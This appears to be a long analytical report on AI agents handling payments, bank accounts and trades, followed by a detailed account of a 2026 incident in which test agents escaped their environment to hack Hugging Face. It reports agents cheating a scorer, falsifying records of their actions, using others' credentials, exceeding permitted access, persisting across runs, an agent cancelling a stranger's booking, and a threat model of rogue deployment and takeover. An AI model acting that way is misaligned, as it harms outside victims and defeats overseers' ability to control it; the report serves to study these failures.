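A *chargeback* is the reversal of a disputed card payment. AP2's signed records can show what the user approved and what the shop sold, but its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves dispute resolution methods out of scope. In the OpenAI scheme, the merchant takes the payment, so it handles complaints as it would for any other order.

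Existing rules don't cover some agent mistakes well. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) lists the problems that card networks' rules cover, including fraud, processing errors, cancelled transactions and goods that never arrive. If an agent buys the wrong toaster from an honest shop, none of these categories fits well, because the toaster arrives as described. Under AP2, the shop may even hold a signed permission to sell it. The customer would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

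### Few purchases so far

Shoppers have been slow to use these schemes. OpenAI launched its Instant Checkout in September 2025 and dropped it the following March. Etsy, an early merchant, saw few sales, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reported that, according to Shopify's president, only about a dozen of the company's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools. Walmart offered some 200,000 products, but shoppers were about three times as likely to buy when they clicked through to its own site, according to Albu's (2026) *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*.

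Interest picked up in September 2026. Meta's personal assistant Muse, which can act on websites for its user, reached first place in Apple's App Store ten days after its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). A week later, PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026) reported that browser-based agents could check out at all of Shopify's eligible merchants. But App Store rankings don't measure purchases, and few agents may be using Shopify's checkouts.

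There seem to be no published rates of disputes, fraud or mistaken purchases for any of these schemes. With so few purchases, the lack of a large loss is weak evidence of how safe the schemes would be if millions of people used them every day.

### Eggs and a gym class

The known errors are small. In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It ordered a dozen for $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying anything, but in this case the only safeguard was the agent's own judgement that it should ask. A $15 limit on the card would have stopped the order regardless of that judgement.

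In a Melbourne case that involved no payment, the loss fell on a stranger. A man asked his OpenClaw assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude, to move him up the waiting list for a popular gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' reservations, and it cancelled the one ahead of his. That moved him from fourth to third, and the agent couldn't restore the other person's place. In a commentary on the case, SC Media recommends that financial firms enforce limits on their own servers, because an agent may find and bypass any rule enforced only on the screen.

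The gym could presumably have fixed this with a phone call. The case is still relevant to payments because a spending limit protects only the agent's owner. Even with a $20 budget, the man's agent could have cancelled the booking.

### Trading agents

Brokerages moved faster than shops to offer AI agents. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced AI trading agents for ordinary customers during 2026. The comparison site Finder reviewed their published terms and found that all five put the risk of a bad decision on the customer. The last column below is a judgement about whether the guardrails cap the loss or only make it less likely.

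| Platform | Responsibility under its terms | Guardrails | Is there a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk; Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit connected agents | Separate account that the customer funds; a notification for each trade; disconnection at any time | Yes, normally the money in the separate account |
| Public | The customer alone decides whether a strategy is suitable and checks the instructions | The customer approves each agent before it starts; it acts only within one brokerage environment | Not below the value of the account |
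| SoFi, through Composer | The customer makes the final decision on every trade | The customer sets trading rules in advance and can test them on past prices | Only if the customer's rules include one |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer takes full responsibility for trading | Separate sub-account; limits on capital, trade size and which assets the agent may trade | Yes, the capital limit |

Robinhood's separate account limits an agent's losses to the money in it, but an agent that can borrow or sell short could lose more. Webull offers less protection because its agent connection gives access directly to the customer's main account, and its disclosures describe no separate one.

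Testing rules on past prices is useful but doesn't cap losses. A strategy that did well from 2015 to 2025 can still lose half the account in 2027. Notifications don't cap losses either, because they arrive after the trade. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which may show what went wrong, but the customer still bears the loss under the terms.

Coinbase also sells Coinbase Advisor, which requires the user's approval before it acts. Coinbase has registered it as an investment adviser with a legal duty to serve the client's interests, but its terms make customers responsible for their own trades.

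In the US, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation doesn't cover losses from bad trades at a brokerage that is still in business. It replaces up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets when a brokerage fails. In June, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and Finder found no public reply.

### Passwords in October 2026

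Those brokerages built connections for agents. Many bank customers took a simpler route and gave an agent their username and password.

On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that the bank would not let in just any outside agent. Over the following week, Charles Schwab and Citigroup described similar blocks, and Wells Fargo's new terms put the risk on the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. On 22 October, Axios reported that large banks were finding unvetted agents inside customers' accounts, some apparently doing things their users had not approved. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents.

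There is fairly little evidence that agents exceeded their instructions. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills described an agent that phoned a bank with a complaint without asking the account holder. But she said the agents were mostly following instructions and weren't draining accounts. A bank sees the login and the attempted transfer but usually not the customer's instructions, so it can't easily know whether the agent exceeded them. Morgan Stanley also blocked agents, but said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms.

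The numbers also seem small. Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money, which its chief executive, Rick Wurster, called "not many" (Hindustan Times, *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*). Nobody has established that any customer lost money (Gulf News, *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*).

JPMorgan and Citigroup still let approved services read balances and transactions but not move money, and Schwab is building something similar. Read-only access strongly limits direct losses because the bank's own systems block transfers, but an agent could leak what it reads or give bad advice.

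### Should banks let agents in?

The banks have a good security argument, because their systems can't distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions, no limit of its own and no separate record of its actions, much like Kiro with an engineer's credentials. Customers who also share their login codes defeat the extra checks that protect them from thieves. JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI* argues that an agent that can only read needs lighter controls than one that reads untrusted material, sees sensitive data and can also act.

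But banks also have money at stake. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. An agent that moved $20,000 from a checking account to one paying 3.3% would earn its user an extra $640 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funding. National Law Review cites an estimate that such moves could cost banks $47 billion a year. A bank that says it is protecting customers from rogue agents may be doing so, but it may also be protecting its own income from agents that work correctly.

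David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that an agent acting with its user's permission is very different from a hacker, even if it breaks the bank's terms. He thinks banks should support such agents, but accepts that the power to move money carries a different level of risk. A commentary in TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* objects to banks choosing which services customers may use, but would still require an agent to ask permission before every transfer. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise every payment out of an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

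The two sides are therefore closer than the headlines suggested. A bank could give an agent its own revocable credential with a limit, say $300 a day to payees the customer has already used. Francis Fong, a technology commentator in Hong Kong, recommends limited credentials like this instead of shared passwords. The customer would get most of the convenience, and the bank would know which requests came from the agent.

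In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that could have settled some of this. It required banks to share account data with services that customers authorise, and banned them from charging for it. Bank trade groups sued, and a court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule. The bureau is now reconsidering whether banks may charge for the data and who counts as a customer's representative.

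The events of October support Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because several large institutions restricted a risky use before it caused any known loss. But the agents already had access to the accounts when the banks acted. The banks also had an interest in keeping deposits, so it is hard to say how much of their caution was about safety.

### When the customer gave the agent the password

In the US, Regulation E protects people when somebody uses their bank account without permission. A customer who reports a stolen card or login within two days of discovering the theft normally loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for slower reports, and after 60 days there may be no limit. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

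These protections cover "unauthorised" transfers. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if it was initiated by someone the customer had given the card or login to, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers. The definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, refers throughout to a "person".

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password and asks it to pay a $120 electricity bill, and it pays $1,200. If the exception applies to agents, she can't claim the $50 limit and has to ask the electricity company to return the overpayment. If she had told the bank the day before that the agent was no longer allowed to pay, the bank would probably be liable. But to stop the payment, the bank would have had to recognise the agent, which is difficult when the agent logs in as her, so changing the password is safer.

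It isn't certain that the exception applies. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, thinks customers may well be liable for their agents' mistakes but treats the question as open. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw warns banks in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that they could end up paying, partly because the rules cover "incorrect" transfers as a separate category from unauthorised ones. A bank would probably answer that it sent exactly the $1,200 requested through the login.

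If the customer was tricked into giving access to a fake "agent" app built to steal passwords, the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that the exception doesn't apply, so the transfer counts as unauthorised. The hardest case is a genuine agent that follows a criminal's instructions hidden in an email, because the customer freely chose the agent but not the criminal, and neither rule was written for this situation.

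The banks' new contracts can't settle who bears the loss on their own. Under JPMorgan's agreement, which takes effect in January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. National Law Review describes Wells Fargo's terms similarly, although Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says only that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a bank can't use a contract to make customers pay more for unauthorised transfers than the regulation allows. So the new terms may matter little if a court decides that the exception doesn't cover agents.

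Credit cards raise a similar problem. The law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and the major networks promise that the cardholder will pay nothing. But use isn't unauthorised if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and an agent that the cardholder set up to shop arguably has that authority.

If customers do bear these losses, the total will also be harder to confirm, as it is when a cloud outage costs many companies a little each. A bank that refunded 20,000 customers would know the total and might have to tell its investors, but if it refused to refund them, each customer would know only their own loss.

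### Why individual limits don't cap the total

Individual spending limits don't prevent large total losses when many customers use the same agent. Suppose 2 million people each set a $500 limit, and a faulty update makes the agent buy the wrong thing for 1% of them in a day. The agent could misspend up to $10 million across 20,000 customers without exceeding anyone's limit.

The individual limits cap the total only at $1 billion (2 million users times $500), which is ten times the threshold for the first warning sign. An error that affected 10% of users would be enough to reach that threshold. If the limits reset every day, the 1% error could also reach it after going unnoticed for ten days.

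The danger comes more from the shared cause than from the average error rate. If each of 2 million users has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $500 on any day, about 200 people lose a total of roughly $100,000 daily, with little variation. If the errors instead all come from one fault, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance of striking everyone on a given day, the long-run average is still $100,000 a day, but the loss arrives as $1 billion about once every 27 years. A company that had run the agent for three years without trouble would have learned very little about this risk.

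These figures don't subtract any money recovered. Shops would take back many unwanted purchases, so a $10 million error made with cards might cost $2 million plus a lot of work for support staff. If the same error were made with instant transfers or cryptocurrency, most of the money could be lost.

Capping the total requires a limit on all users' combined spending, applied by someone who can see that spending. If the 20,000 customers used 500 different banks, the average bank would see only 40 unusual payments, and a shop might see three or four. The company running the agent is better placed to see the total. If its users normally spend $20 a day each, or $40 million altogether, an extra $10 million is a 25% jump. The company could halt purchases automatically when spending rose that far above normal, much as a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading. The limits in AP2's published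 list each apply to one user's permission, so a company would have to add a combined limit separately.

### Deposits that move together

Agents might move some of the largest sums without making a mistake. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically transfer money out of low-interest checking accounts, which banks rely on to fund loans.

People have done this without agents. By 2017, customers in China had moved $268 billion of idle cash into the money-market fund Yu'e Bao, according to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*. Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025) reported McKinsey's estimate that banks worldwide could lose up to $170 billion in profits if they don't adapt to agents that look for better rates. A gradual shift like this would hurt banks but benefit savers, so it is hard to call it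 an AI failure.

A sudden shift would be more dangerous. Suppose a bank has $50 billion in deposits and a popular agent manages a fifth of them. A rival raises its rate, and the agent moves all $10 billion the same afternoon. If the bank has $6 billion in cash, it must quickly borrow the other $4 billion or sell assets, perhaps at a loss. News of the sale could frighten the remaining customers, whose agents would read it within seconds. People with phones can be nearly as fast. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a day.

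Regulators have said little about this in public. According to National Law Review, executives at large banks have spoken to the Federal Reserve about the growth in agents' transactions, and regulators have privately welcomed the October restrictions. Regulators could reasonably worry that agents moving deposits at the same time would cause a bank run, but this hasn't happened, and the restrictions make it less likely for now.

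Spending limits may not help against a bank run, because a customer who moves savings to another account in her own name hasn't spent anything. A daily cap on transfers by agents would slow the run and give the bank time to raise cash, but it would also delay every customer who has a good reason to leave.

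## The Hugging Face intrusion: agents acting for days before they were stopped

A transfer cap that slows a bank run helps only if somebody notices the run and uses the extra time. The best-documented case of how quickly people notice agents doing harm came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Hugging Face cut them off after about two and a half days. OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own.

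OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can hack. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those were probably impossible. Of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

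The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

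### Ten weeks from first message to disclosure

OpenAI intended these agents to work separately. On 12 May one of them left a note asking others for a missing file, and notes like this grew into an improvised message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | Nothing known |
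| Late May | Reached the internet without permission; some posted to Hugging Face with other people's credentials | A team at OpenAI saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders traced a security alert to the test; on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Knocked out an internal software service through heavy use | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
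| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | Nothing known |
| 11 July | Got into Hugging Face's live systems | Nothing known |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off |
| 16–17 July | Stayed active inside OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
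| 19 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut down the tests | OpenAI connected the two investigations and told the public |

Detection failures explain only part of the delay. The June alert worked, and responders identified the test and the message board, but OpenAI let the test continue. A week later, the leaders handling the outage didn't understand the significance of the message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point, but its staff apparently had no clear rule for when to stop them. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

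How long the agents ran unchecked depends on when you start counting. They were inside Hugging Face's live systems for about 58 hours. The alert of 19 July came eleven and a half days after they regained internet access, 22 days after the alert in June, and nearly eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw something wrong. OpenAI halted all use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family that it had missed.

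OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called such monitoring basic. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an incident is easier to catch once it has been studied, and the June alert shows that paging the team may not be enough. It may matter more that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

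Hugging Face did better with less information. An AI system that sorts its security signals flagged the intrusion, which took place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The agents' speed explains why Hugging Face also used AI for the investigation. The company's timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. Most of the actions failed. At a minute per action, checking them as they happened would have taken nearly three people working around the clock.

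### How far the agents got

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These numbers are approximate because the investigators had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

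The intrusion could also continue for days without any one agent running that long. Many runs ended early on 12 July, but the messages remained, and agents that OpenAI launched later could pick up the work of earlier ones. A company that limited each agent to 24 hours might therefore wrongly think it had ruled out an intrusion lasting several days.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 live servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, and the company's internal messaging system. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its own security monitoring tool.

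### What Hugging Face could restore

| Damage | Response | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised servers | Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies | Yes |
| Stolen credentials | Hugging Face cancelled and replaced them | Yes, except for anything the agents had already read with them |
| A change to a private code repository | Somebody closed the draft change before it was released | Yes |
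| Public models, datasets and software packages | Hugging Face found no tampering | Nothing to reverse |
| Copied code and private data | The companies can delete the copies they find | No |

Hugging Face probably rebuilt more systems than it needed to. Its staff had trouble telling real malicious code from exercise material the agents had scattered around, and rebuilt any system they had doubts about, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. This was expensive but sensible, because a clean rebuild doesn't require anyone to understand everything the agents did.

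Unlike PocketOS, whose database was deleted, Hugging Face still has its code and data, but it can't make what was copied secret again. Many of the copies went to OpenAI, which has an interest in cooperating. However, one agent put some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and others stored credentials on outside services. Deleting those copies doesn't show whether a stranger had already downloaded them.

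This part of the damage is irreversible, but it appears modest because the known material is mostly source code, credentials and data from hacking tests. The second warning sign doesn't cover leaks, because it requires data to be missing after thirty days and copying data doesn't remove it. Agents could publish a million people's medical records without meeting that threshold, so leaks need a separate one based on how many people's private information strangers can read.

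### The cost and the missing facts

The only published estimate of the repair cost covers OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI said it had used 3 million hours of processing on specialised AI chips, which three infrastructure experts told Forlini was worth $4 million to $15 million. Some of that money may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget.

The top of that range is only 15% of the $100 million threshold for the first warning sign, but the range leaves out staff time, Hugging Face's rebuild and the training that OpenAI paused. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, was still on hold in late August. That delay could easily have cost more than everything else combined, but OpenAI has published no figure. Whether to count it is also debatable, since OpenAI chose to pause as a precaution.

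The intrusion doesn't seem to have hurt Hugging Face's business much. Less than two months later, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody knows what the price would have been without the intrusion. Delangue chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' activity and a large contribution of computing power for defence, TechSpot reported.

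Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. The report also withholds the name of one outside service where a user's account served as the agents' storage area. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected.

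The outside investigation did not cover the extent of the break-in, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's response, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. Outsiders therefore depend mainly on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face to judge how much damage the agents did. Hugging Face had little reason to minimise what OpenAI's agents had done, but neither company benefits from making its own security look bad.

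Courts and prosecutors may eventually get more from OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and a lawsuit filed by September asks a court to stop its agents from hacking again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability and cyber insurance among the unresolved questions.

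### Half of the third warning sign

The third warning sign combines a time limit of 72 hours with harm to at least ten outside organisations. Counting from 8 July, OpenAI's agents exceeded the time limit several times over. They spent only 58 hours inside Hugging Face, but they were active elsewhere before and after.

The incident doesn't meet the condition on spread. Hugging Face was clearly harmed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services, but found nothing there on a scale similar to the Hugging Face intrusion. Even if each account belonged to a separate organisation that was harmed, the total would be five organisations.

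That low count is less reassuring than it looks, because Hugging Face supplies software and models to many others and has 18 million users and 200,000 business customers. If the agents had been able to alter a popular model, and had used that ability, they might have harmed more than ten organisations within hours, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Hugging Face's checks suggest that nothing like this happened, but they don't show how close the agents came to being able to alter a model.

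### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, entered real systems during tests. Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found three cases by early August. By 9 September it had disclosed four. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses all four.

In those tests, Anthropic's Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They broke into outside systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour in the four cases. British government testers reported a separate incident.

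Meta confirmed one such break-in, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported break-ins by Google's Gemini in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

Anthropic's mistake seems easier to correct than OpenAI's. Checking whether a test machine is connected to the internet is routine, whereas OpenAI's agents got through barriers its engineers had tested. The false instructions given to Claude also make its behaviour harder to interpret, since breaking into a simulated company would be harmless. Still, the malicious package is arguably closer to the third warning sign than anything OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because any stranger could have installed it.

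None of these incidents seems to have caused a large loss. But they affected four leading developers, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one company. METR has counted 44 incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count also includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so the number of break-ins is well below 44.

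Anthropic's cases also show how much the number of known incidents depends on whether developers look for them. Anthropic found the first three only when another company's accident prompted a search. A developer that never searches its logs can honestly report that it knows of no incidents.

### Two runs that ended well

Agents can run for a long time without causing trouble. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to translate about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language. The code was for Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also in 11 days. OpenAI's agents had internet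 access for about 11 days before the alert on 19 July.

In both projects, a person was responsible for the agents' work, and people could check the result before relying on it. A proof checker accepts or rejects every step by fixed rules. The old version of Bun still existed, so its engineers could compare the new version with it and keep the old one if the new one failed. A bad outcome would probably have wasted 11 days and a lot of money on computing.

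These two successes show that a run's length is a poor measure of its danger. A better measure is how much harm agents can do before somebody notices. We can't tell from two successes how often such runs fail, because people are much more likely to publish a finished proof than a project they abandoned after a week.

Suppose agents with access to outside systems break into one new organisation every 12 hours. If people notice after half a day, there is one victim. If they notice after 11 days, there are 22, which is enough for the third warning sign. If instead every organisation the agents enter gives them a way into one more each day, the number doubles daily, and a single victim becomes 2,048 after 11 days. OpenAI's agents showed no sign of spreading like that, but if agents do next time, a delay that was tolerable in July might not be.

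### Was it the last clear warning?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, said in August that she thinks it was a major warning and may be the last one this clear. She was speaking for herself, not for METR.

Cotra's argument starts from how quickly agents' behaviour changed. Six months earlier, in a typical known case of cheating, one agent edited a test to make it pass or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and some tried to falsify records of what they had done. Cotra wrote that this felt more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins with agents taking over the company that made them.

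She expects that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning copies of a model that keep running inside a company without its knowledge or control. These agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. They would gain influence as the company handed over more of its work, and later as governments and armies came to depend on the same models. Her February date applies only to the ability to set up the rogue deployment, not to these later steps.

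She thinks the July agents left so much evidence because they were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to deceive people. Agents that tried to deceive people might leave much less. A company could also decide not to disclose what it found.

"Halfway" is hard to assess because there is no agreed scale from cheating on a test to taking over a company. The later steps also depend on people continuing to hand over control, which they might stop doing after a few more incidents like this one. But her narrower point about evidence seems right. Investigators could reconstruct what happened in July because the agents wrote down their plans and left tens of thousands of messages, and the next group of agents may not leave similar records.

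OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do. In a later test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure was more than a hundred times lower. That reduction makes an intrusion much less likely, but it does not limit the damage one could do.

If a hundredfold reduction applied directly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would remain. Seven might be too few to start an attack, because agents drew one another in through the message board. But they might still be enough to break in, since a single agent found and shared the credentials that helped the others get in. Companies will keep reducing safeguards for tests like this one, so the same conditions will recur.

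The agents did little harm given how much access they had, which is also some reason for optimism. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira noted that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud provider, they asked only for a simulation of it. Some agents refused to join the attack. This is good evidence that the agents weren't trying to wreck anything, but nobody had imposed that restraint on them. With administrator rights, they might have been able to delete a great deal. The failure was small, but nobody has identified a cap on the harm that would make it bounded by the definition used here.

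The claim that people contained the incident is better supported for Hugging Face than for OpenAI. Hugging Face noticed the attack, cut off access and rebuilt its systems before it knew who was responsible, the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But Wijk and colleagues found that activity on the message board peaked on 11 July and that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended early on the 12th, for reasons they couldn't determine. By the time Hugging Face acted on the 13th, part of the attack may already have been over. Agents then stayed active inside OpenAI for another six days.

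Cotra's forecast will be hard to test because she expects later agents to be better hidden. A year with no detected incidents would therefore fit her view almost as well as the optimists'. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a rogue deployment exists at some company in March 2027. If auditors find nothing, and their audit had a 50% chance of catching a real one, that person's estimate should fall to about 5%. If the audit had only a 10% chance of catching one, it should fall only to about 9%.

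The value of finding nothing therefore depends on how thorough the search was. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat.

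## 695 recorded incidents: how many could not be undone, and what the count can prove

Even a thorough investigation of one intrusion can't show how often agents do permanent damage, so researchers have collected incidents in large numbers. The most relevant collection is by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who examined 695 failures and noted which people could stop or repair. No public collection seems to include a $100 million loss from an agent's own decision. Optimists can fairly cite that as evidence, but its strength depends on how the incidents were collected and how losses vary in size.

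### Choosing and coding the 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records from two public repositories: 2,249 from AIAAIC, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. They copied the records in June 2026, before that summer's break-ins. They searched for records that named any of 98 agent products, carried the tag "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each candidate and rejected 255, mostly because the system wasn't an agent or nothing had gone wrong.

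The researchers then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, so the 695 are roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the repositories.

The repositories are also incomplete. Among records with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. If the two repositories had collected incidents independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, of which they together hold 30. The real total is probably higher, because both depend on news coverage and so tend to miss the same incidents.

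The study counts chatbots and voice assistants as agents, so it sorts the incidents by how much the system was doing alone. In the 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part in each step. In one of these, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him, and he could end the conversation by closing the window. Only the 242 high-autonomy cases, in which the system made and carried out decisions while a person delegated, approved or watched, involve systems like the agents that delete files and spend money.

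The researchers also assigned each incident to one or more of 12 types of failure. To check consistency, two of them independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement was 0.95 on autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 on the failure types, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### The failures that people could not stop or repair

Two of the 12 types bear directly on whether a failure was reversible.

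| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) | Total (695) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective repair: the people affected couldn't undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (8.3%) | 42 (6.0%) |
| No timely intervention: people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect | 6 (1.3%) | 54 (22.3%) | 60 (8.6%) |

Not all of the 42 cases without effective repair are irreversible failures in the sense used here. At low autonomy, the problem was usually something the system had written. For example, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the claim came back three days after its removal. The problems at high autonomy came from the system's actions. Wang and colleagues describe two examples: the drive that Google's Antigravity erased, which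 was a serious loss for one person, and the lost place on the gym waiting list, which hardly matters.

The count of 42 may also miss some permanent harms, because this type covers incidents in which the repair itself failed. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016, for instance, appears in the study as an example of a different type, in which a driver relies too heavily on the system.

The 60 cases without timely intervention are easier to interpret, and Knight Capital's loss was similar. But an action that can't be stopped in time can sometimes still be reversed. PocketOS's deletion is one of the 60, and the company got its data back.

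Reversibility is also hard to judge from news reports. Wang and colleagues describe more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails as irreversibly deleted, although Gmail's bin probably still held them. They note that neither repository records whether anyone could undo the outcome, who bore the loss, or how much the agent did after a person's last input. Researchers have to infer these details from articles that journalists often wrote within a day or two of the incident.

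The percentages in the table describe the public record. Wang and colleagues warn that these percentages don't measure how common each failure is in use, and they draw no conclusion from differences between the counts. The repositories probably overrepresent severe failures, consumer products and English-language stories, and underrepresent failures that companies caught internally. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so comparing them with the low-autonomy cases partly compares newer systems with older ones.

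### What the other counts measure

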